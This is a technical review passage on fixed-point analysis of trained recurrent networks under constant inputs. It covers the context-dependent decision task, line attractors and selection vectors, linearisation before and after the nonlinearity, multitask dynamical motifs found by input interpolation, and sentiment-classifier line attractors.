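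To compare whole sets of fixed points, they connected nearest neighbours into a graph for each network and measured how much the graphs differed. The graphs did not group by architecture or activation function, although the states themselves did when compared by how well a linear transformation can align the activity of two networks. The graphs' similarity across architectures is weaker evidence for a common solution than it seems. If a fixed point moves smoothly with the input and the curve it traces does not come close to itself, neighbouring inputs will nearly always have neighbouring fixed points, whatever the network has learned. The eigenvalues are stronger evidence, because the architecture does not force them to match the commanded frequencies.

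Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the same kind of graph for a task in which the network adds up one of two noisy signals. All the fixed points in this task belonged to one input condition and approximated a line attractor. This can be distinguished from a curve of fixed points traced out by varying the input by the eigenvalues, but not by a nearest-neighbour graph. Standard networks had one eigenvalue of about 1 in this task, and gated networks had many close to 1. Another limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the method can only compare networks with the same number of fixed points.

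Later work suggests that ordinary training favours certain solutions that the task does not require. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a network for the adding task that does not keep its running total on a line of fixed points. The network has unstable fixed points with oscillating modes but does not appear to use them directly for memory. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) started from a trained flip-flop network and gradually changed its weights while keeping the error below 0.01. As the weights changed, a continuous surface with eight distinct regions replaced the eight attractors. Neither result concerns the sine-wave task, where a single unstable fixed point per frequency has so far appeared across architectures.

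## Context signals held on, with the evidence off or on

Many tasks combine a steady input with a fluctuating one. The analyst can hold the steady input at its value, as for the sine-wave generator, but still has to choose a value for the fluctuating input. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, studied a network that receives two noisy streams of evidence and a context signal that determines which stream counts. To find fixed points, they kept the context signal on and switched the evidence off. Later work on the same task also held the evidence on and found a different set of fixed points.

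### The task and the network

Two macaque monkeys watched dots that moved mainly left or right and were mainly red or green. The strength of the motion and colour signals varied at random between trials. A marker on the screen indicated whether to judge motion or colour, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers in the two contexts.

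In both monkeys, the motion signals that Mante and colleagues recorded in the prefrontal cortex contradicted the idea that the brain filters out the irrelevant signal before it reaches that area. Strong irrelevant motion shifted the population's activity further along the direction that encodes motion than relevant motion of medium strength did, yet it had almost no effect on the choice. For colour, the recordings from one monkey did not settle whether such filtering occurs.

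To look for another mechanism, they trained a recurrent network on a similar task. Its units receive a motion input, a colour input and two context inputs. At every time step, the motion and colour inputs are drawn randomly from normal distributions whose means give the strength of the evidence on that trial. Each context input stays constant at 0 or 1. At the end of the stimulus, the output has to be +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the relevant evidence. Training specified only this answer, and the irrelevant stream had no effect on the trained network's output.

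### Two lines with the evidence off

Mante and colleagues searched for fixed points separately in the motion and colour contexts, "in the absence of sensory inputs", so they held the context signal at its usual value and set both streams of evidence to zero. If positive and negative evidence are equally common, zero is also the average evidence over all trials, but the average within any one trial is either positive or negative. If the context inputs were also set to zero, the input would not specify a task.

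In each context, the search found many fixed points arranged approximately in a line, with a stable attractor at each end, one for an output of +1 and the other for −1. At the points in between, one eigenvalue is close to zero and all the others have strongly negative real parts (in continuous time). The state therefore returns quickly to the line but hardly moves along it, so each line approximates a line attractor. The two lines lie in different parts of the state space and never exist at the same time, because each belongs to the system with the input frozen for its own context.

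The position along the line represents the evidence accumulated so far. While the evidence is on, however, the state does not move on the line but parallel to it, at a distance proportional to the strength of the evidence. When the evidence stops, the state falls back to the line. A linear approximation explains both observations. Let δ be the displacement from a fixed point, e the evidence, J the recurrent Jacobian and B the input Jacobian for the evidence:

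dδ/dt = Jδ + Be.

Treat the eigenvalue near zero as exactly zero. J then has a right eigenvector ρ with Jρ = 0, which points along the line, and a left eigenvector s with sᵀJ = 0. Scale them so that s·ρ = 1. Multiplying the equation by sᵀ removes the recurrent term:

d(s·δ)/dt = sᵀBe.

s·δ is the accumulated decision. It grows at a constant rate under constant evidence and holds its value when the evidence stops. The other modes decay, so under constant evidence they settle at a displacement from the line proportional to e. The linear system would then move along the line forever, but in the network the attractors at the ends stop it.

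### How the network selects a stream

Mante and colleagues call s the selection vector. To test its role, they started the network at a fixed point and applied a pulse of motion or colour lasting one millisecond. A pulse that displaces the state by i leads, after the other modes have decayed, to a displacement of

(s·i)ρ.

The final effect of a pulse depends only on its component along the selection vector s, not on its component along the line. Motion pulses pushed the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. The relaxation after the pulse then carried the state further in the same direction in the motion context and took it back in the colour context. During this relaxation s·δ stays constant, so the state moves at right angles to s. The selection vector changes between contexts, while the direction of the line stays nearly the same. In each context, s has a large component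 along the relevant input and is orthogonal to the irrelevant one.

Selection does not require a line attractor. When Mante and colleagues trained a network only on strong evidence and without internal noise, it developed a saddle between the two choice attractors, with slow points only near the saddle. This network did not need to accumulate evidence for long, because the answer was clear early. Another network had to reproduce an urgency signal, which pushes towards a decision as time passes. In each context, it had a single stable fixed point and a curve of slow points along which the state drifted towards that fixed point. Both networks used a selection vector to choose the stream. The fixed points found with the evidence off therefore depend on the noise and timing in training as well as on the task.

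### The same task with the evidence held on

Marraffa and colleagues analysed a 100-unit network for this task under both input conditions. In their version, each trial begins with only the context signal on. Then each stream switches to one of six constant values (±0.009, ±0.036 or ±0.15) and stays there. The units also receive noise, which the researchers removed for most of the analysis. Without noise, the inputs are constant within each part of the trial, so each part has its own exact frozen-input system.

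With the evidence off in context 2, where the second stream is relevant, Marraffa and colleagues found a stable fixed point near the starting state and two more stable points, one for each choice. The slowest mode at the central point decays much more slowly than the rest, so states converge quickly on a curve through the point and then move slowly along the curve towards it. They argue that this curve is the line Mante and colleagues reported, and that it contains slow points instead of a continuum of fixed points. They also object that the threshold for accepting slow points is subjective, and that linear approximations are not valid around them. The second objection goes too far, since a linear approximation can include the small constant term, as in the moving-average network, although the guarantee of the Hartman–Grobman theorem does not extend to slow points.

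As with the ring attractor, the two descriptions differ mainly over long times. On the slow curve, a partial decision near the centre gradually fades as the state returns to the central point. Simulating a given network with the evidence off for many times the length of a trial would show whether this happens.

With the relevant stream at 0.15 and the irrelevant one at 0.036, the central stable point is gone. The two choice attractors remain, and between them is an unstable fixed point with a single repelling direction. States leave the unstable point along a curve that leads to one attractor on each side. A one-variable polynomial equation for the position on this curve reproduces the motion of all 100 units with a normalised error of about 0.03. The unstable point separates the two choices. The attractor for the correct choice has the larger basin on the curve, and the network makes the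 correct choice if it starts inside that basin.

### Four bifurcations near zero evidence

To connect the two pictures, Marraffa and colleagues varied the relevant evidence from −0.15 to 0.15 and held the irrelevant evidence at 0.036. The choice attractors persisted throughout. Four saddle-node bifurcations occurred between them, all with the relevant evidence in the range from about −0.015 to 0.020. Two of the bifurcations each created a pair of fixed points, one stable and one unstable, and the other two each removed such a pair.

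The slow motion along the line explains why so little evidence changes the fixed points. Let z be the position along the line, v(z) the speed at which the state drifts there without evidence, and g the effect of the relevant evidence on z. To a first approximation,

dz/dt = v(z) + g e,

so fixed points lie where v(z) = −g e. On an approximate line attractor v is tiny, and a small e is enough to exceed it everywhere in the middle of the line. Close to a choice attractor the drift is stronger, so the attractor and an unstable point beside it can survive. If v had a single stable zero in the middle, two bifurcations would be enough over the whole range, one to create the central point and one to remove it. Four bifurcations imply that the drift along the trained line is less regular than this.

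The network has two stable fixed points and one unstable one at evidence values of both −0.15 and 0.15, but the two unstable points are different. As the evidence goes from −0.15 to 0.15, the first unstable point disappears and the second emerges from a different bifurcation. Someone who searched only at these two values might conclude that a single unstable point had moved along the line. The slope formula for input-conditioned fixed points would fail at each of these fold bifurcations. The slow curve persists through all four bifurcations and deforms smoothly with the input, so it is better to follow across input values than any single fixed point.

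The weakest evidence used in training, ±0.009, falls inside the range where the bifurcations occur, so the network may have additional fixed points at that strength. The simple picture of one boundary between two choices is safe for evidence of ±0.036 and ±0.15.

Changing the irrelevant stream had much less effect. Marraffa and colleagues held the relevant evidence fixed and varied the irrelevant evidence from −0.036 to 0.036. The slow curve and the motion along it stayed almost the same, as expected of a network that ignores the stream. However, this range leaves out the strongest evidence used in training, ±0.15.

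They also gave the two streams opposite values, −0.15 and 0.15, and gradually replaced the signal for context 1 with the signal for context 2. The number and stability of the fixed points did not change, but the unstable point moved along the curve. Halfway through, states that started near zero began to converge on the other choice. With strong evidence on, the context can therefore reverse the choice without any bifurcation, although the mixed context signals used here never occur in the task.

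### What each input condition describes

The system with the evidence off describes how the network holds a partial decision. If the dots disappear before the state reaches a choice attractor, the state falls back to the line and keeps its position there for some time. The system with the evidence on would wrongly predict that the state continues to an attractor. With the evidence off, one frozen-input system per context is also enough to find the selection vector, and with it the effect of any small pulse.

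With the evidence on, the fixed points show where the network ends up if the evidence lasts. They locate the boundary between the choices, which no longer depends on small displacements from a line. But each combination of evidence and context has its own frozen-input system, so six values per stream and two contexts give 72 systems. The final attractor also does not show how much evidence the network had accumulated at any earlier time.

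Marraffa and colleagues present their account as an alternative to the line attractor. They argue, among other things, that the direction in which the input pushes the state along the slow curve does not determine the choice. At a relevant input of 0.036, for example, this push points towards the wrong choice, but the network still chooses correctly. This is compatible with the account of Mante and colleagues, who had already found that the push along the line predicts the choice poorly and introduced the selection vector for that reason. The two accounts disagree about whether the line consists of fixed points. The evidence-on analysis also adds the boundary, which a linear approximation around a single point on the line cannot contain.

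Neither input condition includes the noise. Marraffa and colleagues added bounded noise back for the period with the evidence off and found that the central fixed point becomes a moving reference trajectory that still attracts nearby states. Their method assumes weak noise, and its results for this period may not apply to fluctuating evidence near one of the bifurcations. A constant evidence input may also be the wrong model for the monkeys. In the recordings, the motion and colour signals faded before the dots disappeared, whereas in the network of Mante and colleagues they lasted as long as the stimulus. This suggests the evidence reaching the prefrontal cortex weakens once the monkey has decided.

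### Context sets the gain of each unit

The context signal adds the same constant to a unit's input at every step, so it cannot favour one stream by simple addition. It works because the units are nonlinear. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023), in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs) before vs after*, derive the effect for the standard discrete-time network. Each unit first sums its inputs and then applies the activation function f. Call the vector of sums a (the activations) and the vector of outputs r = f(a) (the activities). With evidence e(t), input weights B and a constant vector c for the context,

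a(t) = W r(t−1) + B e(t) + c.

When the evidence is off, the network settles at a fixed point that satisfies

a* = W f(a*) + c.

Changing the context input c changes the operating point a*. The slope of f at a*_j is the gain of unit j, the factor by which the unit scales small changes in its input. For tanh, the gain is 1 when the activation is 0 and approaches 0 as the unit saturates. The gains form a diagonal matrix D, with D_jj = f′(a*_j), so the context determines D through the operating point. The same applies to the rule inputs that specify which task a multitask network should perform.

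### Linearising before or after the nonlinearity

The analyst can take either a or r as the state of the network. Both describe the same computation, but their linear approximations look different. For small displacements from the fixed point,

δa(t) = W D δa(t−1) + B e(t),

δr(t) = D W δr(t−1) + D B e(t).

In the equation for a, the recurrent Jacobian is WD and the input Jacobian is B. Since B is the same in every context, the effect of context can appear only in the recurrent Jacobian. In the equation for r, the recurrent Jacobian is DW and the input Jacobian is DB, so context can change both.

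The equations are equivalent because δr = D δa to first order. Multiplying the equation for a by D gives the equation for r. The eigenvalues of WD and DW are therefore the same, and their eigenvectors are related by

ρ_r = D ρ_a and s_a = D s_r.

The first relation converts the direction of the line and the second converts the selection vector, so s_a·Be = s_r·DBe. Both versions predict the same final effect of the evidence and differ only in how they divide it between the input and the selection vector. The conversion works in both directions only if every gain is nonzero. A rectifier unit that is switched off has a gain of zero, so small changes in its activation do not affect its activity and cannot be recovered from it.

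### A two-unit example

An example network has two tanh units, each with its own stream of evidence, so B is the identity matrix. All four recurrent weights are 5/6. The constant inputs are c = (−0.745, 0.698) in context A and the same numbers in reverse order in context B. In context A, the network has a fixed point at activations (0, 1.444), where the activities are (0, 0.894). The gains are 1 − 0² = 1 for unit 1 and 1 − 0.894² = 0.2 for unit 2. In context B, these values are swapped between the units.

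Both Jacobians have eigenvalues 1 and 0. The eigenvalue of 1, from 5/6 × (1 + 0.2), means that the linear system stores a displacement permanently. Unit 1 now receives a pulse of 0.1 for a single step.

| | Before tanh, context A | Before tanh, context B | After tanh, context A | After tanh, context B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the pulse | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (0.02, 0) |
| Direction of the line, ρ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.2) | (0.2, 1) |
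| Selection vector, s | (0.83, 0.17) | (0.17, 0.83) | (0.83, 0.83) | (0.83, 0.83) |
| Stored displacement, s·i | 0.083 | 0.017 | 0.083 | 0.017 |

The stored displacement is five times as large in context A as in context B, whether the analyst uses activations (before the tanh) or activities (after it). In activations, the input is the same in both contexts but the selection vector changes, so an analyst who works only with them would conclude that the network selects the stream through its recurrence. An analyst who works only with activities would conclude that the network weakens the irrelevant input, because there the input changes and the selection vector stays the same.

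The example also reproduces the pulse experiment. In context A, before the tanh, a pulse of 0.1 on either unit initially moves the state by 0.071 along the line. After one more step, this displacement has grown to 0.118 for the relevant pulse, on unit 1, and shrunk to 0.024 for the irrelevant pulse, on unit 2.

The linear system makes the network's memory look more persistent than it is. Here the eigenvalue of 1 comes from a fold rather than a line of fixed points, and the quadratic terms cause a slow drift. After the pulse on unit 1 in context A, the drift is about 1% of the displacement per step.

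If both context inputs are zero, the network has an unstable fixed point at activations (0, 0) and stable ones at about (1.51, 1.51) and (−1.51, −1.51). The two units have equal gains at each of these points, so neither stream has an advantage, and a search at zero input would not reveal the selection between streams.

### Dividing the effect of context

Larger networks can combine both mechanisms. For a pulse on a given stream, let i_A and i_B be the effective inputs in the two contexts and s_A and s_B the selection vectors. The difference in the stored displacement splits exactly into two terms:

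s_A·i_A − s_B·i_B = ½(s_A + s_B)·(i_A − i_B) + ½(s_A − s_B)·(i_A + i_B).

The first term on the right measures the change in the input, and the second measures the change in the selection vector. Zhang (2025) calls these mechanisms input modulation and selection vector modulation, in a study of a similar task where rats judged either the location or the frequency of randomly timed sounds. In the two-unit network, the total difference is 0.067. The second term accounts for all of it before the tanh, and the first term accounts for all of it after the tanh.

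In the linearisation after the nonlinearity, the selection vector can change with context too. Suppose a stream enters through a unit whose gain is the same in both contexts, and this unit passes the signal to a second unit whose gain depends on the context. The effective input is then constant, but its influence on the stored value changes at the second unit. Both linearisations attribute this change to the selection vector. Therefore, only linearising after the nonlinearity can separate a change at the entry point from a change further along.

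Mante and colleagues linearised the activations, which Pagan and colleagues point out excluded input modulation from the analysis. Mante's network selects the relevant stream after the evidence arrives, but the changing selection vector does not show how much of the selection happens at the first nonlinearity and how much in the later recurrent steps.

For brain recordings, the activities are usually the more natural variable because they correspond to firing rates, while activations resemble membrane potentials. Mante and colleagues found only a small reduction in the irrelevant signal in their recordings, and considered it too small to explain the behaviour. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) made this conclusion less certain in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*. They fitted linear models with external inputs to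 prefrontal recordings from monkeys performing context-dependent integration. A model in which context changed the recurrence described the data as well as one in which context slightly changed the inputs.

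## Tracking fixed points from one task period to the next

In many tasks the input stays constant during a trial except at a few moments, such as when a cue identifies the task, a stimulus appears or disappears, or a signal to respond arrives. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on 15 tasks of this kind. They treated each period of a trial as a separate frozen-input system and examined how the fixed points of one period or task relate to those of another.

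Driscoll and colleagues' networks have 20 inputs. The fixation input is 1 while the network has to withhold its response and 0 when it has to respond. Four stimulus inputs carry two directions on a circle, each coded as A sin θ and A cos θ, where A is the strength of the stimulus. The remaining 15 are rule inputs, one per task, and only the current task's input is 1 throughout the trial, while the others are 0. Two outputs give the sine and cosine of the response direction, and a third shows whether the network is still fixating. Driscoll and colleagues trained the networks with noise but removed it for the analysis, so the input is exactly constant within each period.

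### A memory task, period by period

In the MemoryPro task, the network receives a direction, retains it after the stimulus ends, and then responds in the same direction. The table describes a 256-unit network trained only on this task, with the rule input on in every period.

| Period | Fixation | Stimulus | Length in training (ms) | Fixed points | Where the state goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
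| Context | 1 | off | 300–700 | a ring, and one point at its centre | the central point |
| Stimulus | 1 | on | 200–1,600 | a separate set for each stimulus | a point that depends on the stimulus |
| Memory | 1 | off | 200–1,600 | the same as in the context period | the place on the ring for that stimulus |
| Response | 0 | off | 300–700 | a new ring, oriented differently | the place on the new ring for that stimulus |

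The stimulus period needs one frozen-input system for each combination of direction and strength, while the other three periods need only two systems in total. Driscoll and colleagues drew the length of each period at random from a wide range to make the start of the next period unpredictable, and they report that this simplified the fixed points. With predictable timing, a network could rely on a well-timed movement of the state, but with unpredictable timing it needs a state it can hold until the next period starts.

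The two rings differ in how they lie relative to the output weights. Write the points on a ring as

h(θ) = c + r (p cos θ + q sin θ),

where c is the centre, r the radius, and p and q are two perpendicular unit vectors. An output with weights w then receives

w·h(θ) = w·c + r (w·p cos θ + w·q sin θ).

In the memory period, w·p and w·q are close to zero for the two direction outputs, so the network can store any θ without affecting its response. In the response period, these products are not zero, so the output depends on θ.

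### The same fixed points, used differently

The context and memory periods have identical inputs: the rule and fixation inputs are on and the stimulus is off. They are therefore the same frozen-input system, with the same fixed points. The state approaches the centre in the context period and the ring in the memory period only because it starts from a different place.

A model with two variables shows how this can work. Let r be the distance from the centre, let the angle θ stay constant, and let

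dr/dt = r (r² − ¼)(1 − r²).

The centre, r = 0, is a stable fixed point, and every point on the circle r = 1 is a fixed point that attracts along the radius. A repelling circle at r = ½ separates them. A state that starts at r = 0.4 returns to the centre and loses its angle, but a state that starts at r = 0.6 moves out to the circle r = 1 and keeps its angle. The stimulus therefore has to carry the state across the repelling circle, much as a pulse carries the state of a flip-flop across the boundary between two memories. An analyst could not tell from the list of fixed points alone which of them serve the context period and which serve the memory.

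The centre may not be stable in every network. Under this shared input, the multitask network in which Marraffa and colleagues described an imperfect ring also has a fixed point with two repelling directions, presumably inside the ring. The state of such a network could linger near the centre during the context period, but with enough time it would drift out to the ring before any stimulus appeared. The network might still perform the task, since the stimulus period has its own fixed points and the state could reach the right one from either the centre or the ring. A simulation with a context period far longer than 700 ms would show whether the state stays at the centre.

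### Input interpolation

To relate the fixed points of two input conditions, such as two rule inputs, Driscoll and colleagues searched for fixed points at a series of inputs between the two conditions.

1. Choose two inputs, u₁ and u₂.
2. Form u(α) = (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂ and raise α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives 21 inputs including both ends.
3. Hold each u(α) constant and search for the fixed points.
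4. At each α, run the network from the start of the context period and select the fixed point closest to its state at the end of the period of interest. Driscoll and colleagues call this the relevant fixed point.
5. Measure the distance between the relevant fixed points at neighbouring values of α, and compute the largest real part among the eigenvalues of the recurrent Jacobian at each of them.

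They use "dynamical motif" to mean the dynamics around a set of fixed points that carry out a computation under a given input. If the relevant fixed point stays in about the same place and keeps about the same local dynamics, they count the two conditions as sharing a motif. If they find a bifurcation between the two conditions, they count the motifs as distinct. The selection in step 4 is necessary because several to hundreds of fixed points from other periods can move through the state space at the same time.

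They searched with the FixedPointFinder toolbox and accepted points with q, as Sussillo and Barak define it, below a limit between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹⁵, which they chose case by case to bring out the relevant dynamics. The state moves by about 0.045 per step at q = 10⁻³ and by less than 10⁻⁷ at q = 10⁻¹⁵, so some of the "fixed points" in their plots are slow points.

The eigenvalue test uses the largest real part, but stability in these discrete-time networks depends on the eigenvalues' magnitudes. An eigenvalue of 0.95 + 0.4i, for example, has a real part below 1 but a magnitude of about 1.03, so the test would miss the start of an oscillation. This probably matters little for these tasks, in which Driscoll and colleagues found no limit cycles.

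### From memory to response

Only the fixation input changes between the memory and response periods, so the interpolation lowers it from 1 to 0. In the network trained on MemoryPro alone, Driscoll and colleagues found an approximate ring attractor at every step of the interpolation. As α rose, the ring rotated smoothly from an orientation that does not affect the direction outputs to one that does. They concluded that the network uses a single ring attractor for both periods.

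In a later study, *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026) found a different result in another network. They trained it on all 15 tasks together and varied the fixation input in the same way. They used numerical continuation, which follows each branch of fixed points from one input value to the next instead of linking the results of separate searches. For MemoryPro, they found a family of fixed points arranged roughly in a ring near a fixation input of 1, but a single stable fixed point at 0. Branches changed stability between these two input values. In simulations with the fixation input at 0, states from different starting points converged to the single fixed point.

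A network with only one stable fixed point in the response period has to produce its answer before its state reaches that point. This is possible because the response period lasts at most 700 ms in the training scheme of Driscoll and colleagues. If the collapse to the fixed point is slow compared with that, the state could stay near a ring of slow points for the whole response, and a search with a loose threshold would find a ring. If the collapse is fast, the two networks respond in different ways. In either case, the task does not require the smooth rotation of a ring, which is a finding about particular networks.

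Hazelden and Shea-Brown also measured how strongly the network's trajectories respond to small changes in its weights. This sensitivity grows near a bifurcation because disturbances decay slowly and their effects add up. For MemoryPro, it peaked in the same range of fixation inputs where the continuation found fixed points on the border of stability or branches that changed stability. In the other tasks, it peaked elsewhere. A peak can show which range to search, but it does not establish a bifurcation. Disturbances along a ring attractor also persist, so the sensitivity can be high there even if no fixed point appears, vanishes or changes stability. Hazelden and Shea-Brown treat high sensitivity as a diagnostic that other slow changes could also trigger.

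### Between the Pro and Anti rules

The MemoryAnti task has the same stimuli as MemoryPro, but the correct response is in the opposite direction. Driscoll and colleagues trained a 256-unit network on both tasks and interpolated between the two rule inputs separately for each task period.

In the context period, a stable central point and a ring of fixed points existed at every α, as in the network with one task. In the stimulus period, a given stimulus produced two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them, again at every α. The unstable point moved smoothly as the rule changed, so the state went to one stable point under the Anti rule and to the other under the Pro rule. After that, both tasks used the same ring for memory and response, with the state at the position matching the required response. The network therefore reverses the direction while the stimulus is on, and in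 MemoryAnti it stores the response direction rather than the stimulus direction.

Driscoll and colleagues also trained networks nearly ten times as large, without noise, and these shared fixed points between tasks too, so the sharing did not come from a shortage of units. The arrangement of the fixed points differed from one network to another.

In a network of 128 units trained on all 15 tasks, they found both shared and separate motifs. Two category tasks require the network to judge whether two successive stimuli lie in the same half of the circle. To remember the first stimulus, the network used the same two point attractors in both tasks, one per category, and discarded the exact direction. It used one ring for two other tasks that require remembering a direction.

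The category tasks also shared an unstable fixed point in the stimulus period. Its repelling direction was roughly at right angles to the boundary between the categories, so it pushed the state away from the boundary. Driscoll and colleagues departed from step 4 and followed the closest unstable point because it seemed more relevant to the decision. The two tasks also shared the closest fixed point overall, which was stable.

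The contrasting pair of tasks was DelayAnti, which requires a delayed response in the opposite direction, and ReactPro, which requires an immediate response in the same direction. During the stimulus period, the relevant fixed point jumped at some α between the two rules, and the largest real part of the eigenvalues crossed 1. Driscoll and colleagues classified the motifs as distinct. This shows that two tasks in the same network can fail the test, but it is an easy case because the tasks differ in both the timing and the direction of the response.

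### Whether a smooth path means one mechanism

Noise sometimes gave the network the intermediate inputs for single steps during training, although Driscoll and colleagues say it never received them. The noise on each input had a standard deviation of √0.1, or about 0.32, so a fixation input with a nominal value of 1 fell below 0.5 on about 6% of steps. But each step replaces only a fifth of a unit's activity, and this averaging alone reduces the noise to a standard deviation of about 0.1. The network never had to work under an input that stayed near 0.5, so training did not directly shape its fixed points there.

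A smooth path can also arise without any shared computation. The linear unit h(t) = 0.5h(t−1) + u has a single fixed point, which moves smoothly between any two inputs. The same is true of a large network with weak recurrent weights, so all of its tasks would pass the test, even before training. Passing is therefore informative only in a network where bifurcations could have occurred. The DelayAnti and ReactPro pair is some evidence that they could have in the 15-task network, but a network trained on one task has no pair of tasks to compare.

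Even a genuine smooth path of fixed points only describes what would happen if the input changed slowly, but in the task the input jumps. Suppose a unit has attractors at c − 1 and c + 1 and an unstable point at c, and the input moves c from 0 to 3. All three points shift smoothly and none disappears. If c changes slowly enough, a state that starts at the upper attractor, 1, follows it to 4. If c jumps, the state is still at 1 when the attractors are at 2 and 4, so it settles at the lower one, 2. To find where the state goes after a jump, the analyst has to start the network from its state at the end of one period and run it under the next period's input. The trajectories that Driscoll and colleagues recorded in the response period provide this check for MemoryPro, since they reach the correct directions.

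A step of 0.05 can also be too coarse. In the context-dependent decision network of Marraffa and colleagues, all four bifurcations lie close to zero evidence. If an analyst interpolated from −0.15 to 0.15 in 20 equal steps, only about three of the 21 inputs would fall in the range where they occur. Comparing each fixed point with the position the slope formula predicts would help detect the bifurcations.

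A loose threshold for q can also hide bifurcations. If a ring consists mostly of slow points, with a few true fixed points among them, the true ones can merge and vanish while the ring remains, and the search would still find a smooth path. Such a path is evidence that the ring as a whole persists, which is what matters for a memory of one or two seconds, but it does not rule out a bifurcation.

The relevant fixed point can also jump without a bifurcation. In the stimulus period of the Pro and Anti network, all three fixed points persist from one rule to the other, but the state ends at a different stable point under each rule. If the analyst followed the point closest to the final state, it would jump at some α because the state has crossed the boundary between two attractors. The eigenvalues would not show whether a bifurcation had occurred, since after the jump they would come from a different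 fixed point. Following the original branch, as numerical continuation does, distinguishes a bifurcation from a switch between attractors.

Nor does a real bifurcation on the straight path prove that two motifs are distinct, as Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge. Another path between the same two inputs may avoid it. A standard example is the equation

dx/dt = u + vx − x³,

with two inputs, u and v. Take the ends (u, v) = (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Each has a single fixed point, at about −1.32 and 1.32. On the straight path between them v stays at 1, and the equation has three fixed points while |u| is below 0.385, so a pair appears and a pair later vanishes. Now lower v to −1 first, then move u from −1 to 1, and then raise v back to 1. The equation has exactly one fixed point all the way, and it moves smoothly from −1.32 to 1.32. Since nobody can check every path through 20 inputs, Driscoll and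 colleagues claim that motifs are shared when the straight path is smooth, but do not claim that they are definitely separate when it isn't.

Two of their other experiments test for shared motifs without intermediate inputs. In one, they silenced groups of units in the 15-task network. Silencing a group that was active in delayed responses impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the fixed points of the stimulus period hardly changed, but in the response period the ring no longer rotated into the orientation that affects the outputs. The tasks therefore depend on the same units for this rotation, which is more direct evidence of a common mechanism than a smooth path is. However, the group boundaries are partly arbitrary because they depend on a threshold in the clustering method.

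In the other experiment, they trained networks on some tasks, froze all the weights, and then trained only the rule input for MemoryAnti. This input adds one constant to each unit, so the network can learn the new task only with dynamics its existing connections can already produce. After training on DelayAnti and MemoryPro, which together contain the reversal and the memory, networks learned MemoryAnti about as quickly as after training on all 14 other tasks. After training on DelayPro and MemoryPro, which lack the reversal, learning was slow and variable. In this experiment, faster learning went with a smooth interpolation path. The path from the DelayAnti rule to the new rule was smooth in the stimulus period, while the path from the DelayPro rule showed a qualitative change.

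### Input-dependent fixed points as a benchmark

Researchers now use the same tasks to test methods that infer a brain circuit's dynamics from recordings of its neurons. The true dynamics of a brain are unknown, so Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, generate artificial recordings from trained networks whose dynamics they can inspect. One of their three datasets comes from a gated network trained on the 15 tasks. In MemoryPro, this network has a ring of stable fixed points during the memory period, and in the response period the ring has a different orientation that produces the correct output. This agrees with the original result, which came from a different architecture, although Driscoll and Sussillo also co-wrote the benchmark paper. The published comparison covers the two periods but not the inputs between them.

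The benchmark's fixed-point finder takes a constant, user-specified input, so an analyst can apply the same input to the trained network and to a model fitted to its artificial recordings, then compare their fixed points in each task period. Versteeg and colleagues offer this comparison as a visual check alongside numerical scores for how well a model reproduces the activity.

Their results on another dataset, the three-bit flip-flop, show why the check is useful. In most experiments the inputs to a brain area are unknown, so a model has to infer them together with the dynamics. Versteeg and colleagues fitted several such models and found that some reproduced the network's internal activity almost perfectly even though their inferred inputs were badly wrong. In such a model, a stored memory can depend on a lasting input instead of an attractor. They compared the fixed points of two models,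 and only the model with accurate inputs had the expected arrangement.

Period-by-period analysis doesn't apply to the third dataset. Its network controls a simulated six-muscle arm and continually receives the muscles' lengths and speeds and the hand's position. These inputs change at every moment, partly because of the network's own commands, so a trial has no periods of constant input. Versteeg and colleagues examined the network's activity directly and found rotations that varied smoothly with the size and direction of a push to the hand, but they describe the underlying computation as not yet well understood.

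## Zero input in networks that read text

Unlike a flip-flop network between pulses, a text classifier has no resting condition with zero input, because it receives a new word at every step. Most studies of these networks have nevertheless searched for fixed points at x = 0, partly for convenience. If x* = 0, the displacement x − x* is the word vector, and the linear system represents a text as a sum of contributions, one per word. Another reason is that most words in a text carry no evidence about its class. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggested that a string of neutral words might affect a sentiment classifier much as no input would. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2024) gives the physical reason that at zero input the system evolves without energy from outside.

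None of this guarantees that the network behaves the same way under zero input as it does while reading text. The meaning of a zero input depends on how the inputs are coded, and training never specifies how the network should respond to it.

### A line of slow points for sentiment

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a text is positive or negative. They used 500,000 reviews from Yelp, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. On each dataset they trained a standard network and three gated ones: an LSTM, a GRU (gated recurrent unit) and a UGRNN (update gate RNN).

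Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Over 1,000 test reviews, two or three directions captured about 90% of the variance of its states. When they started the network from a state it had visited during a review and gave it no input, the state almost stopped changing within a few steps. A search for slow points at zero input, also started from visited states, found about 500 of them along a curve. The curve runs in the direction of the output weights, so the state's position along it gives the network's current prediction.

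The slowest mode at these points has a relaxation time of about 1,000 words, and the next two have relaxation times of about 100 words. An average Yelp review has about 175 words. Over that length, a displacement along the slowest mode decays to about 84% of its initial size (e^(−175/1000)), while one along a mode with a relaxation time of 100 words decays to 17%. The curve therefore acts as an approximate line attractor over the length of a review.

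To find out how words move the state along the line, they calculated the lasting effect of a word x,

(ℓ · J_inp x) r,

where ℓ is the selection vector, as in the context-dependent network, and r is the direction of the slowest mode, which lies along the line. The number ℓ · J_inp x was clearly positive or negative for words with positive or negative sentiment, with opposite signs for the two groups, and close to zero for neutral words. These results are averages over 100 words of each kind, which they chose by the weights of a separate classifier. The pattern held at all the slow points.

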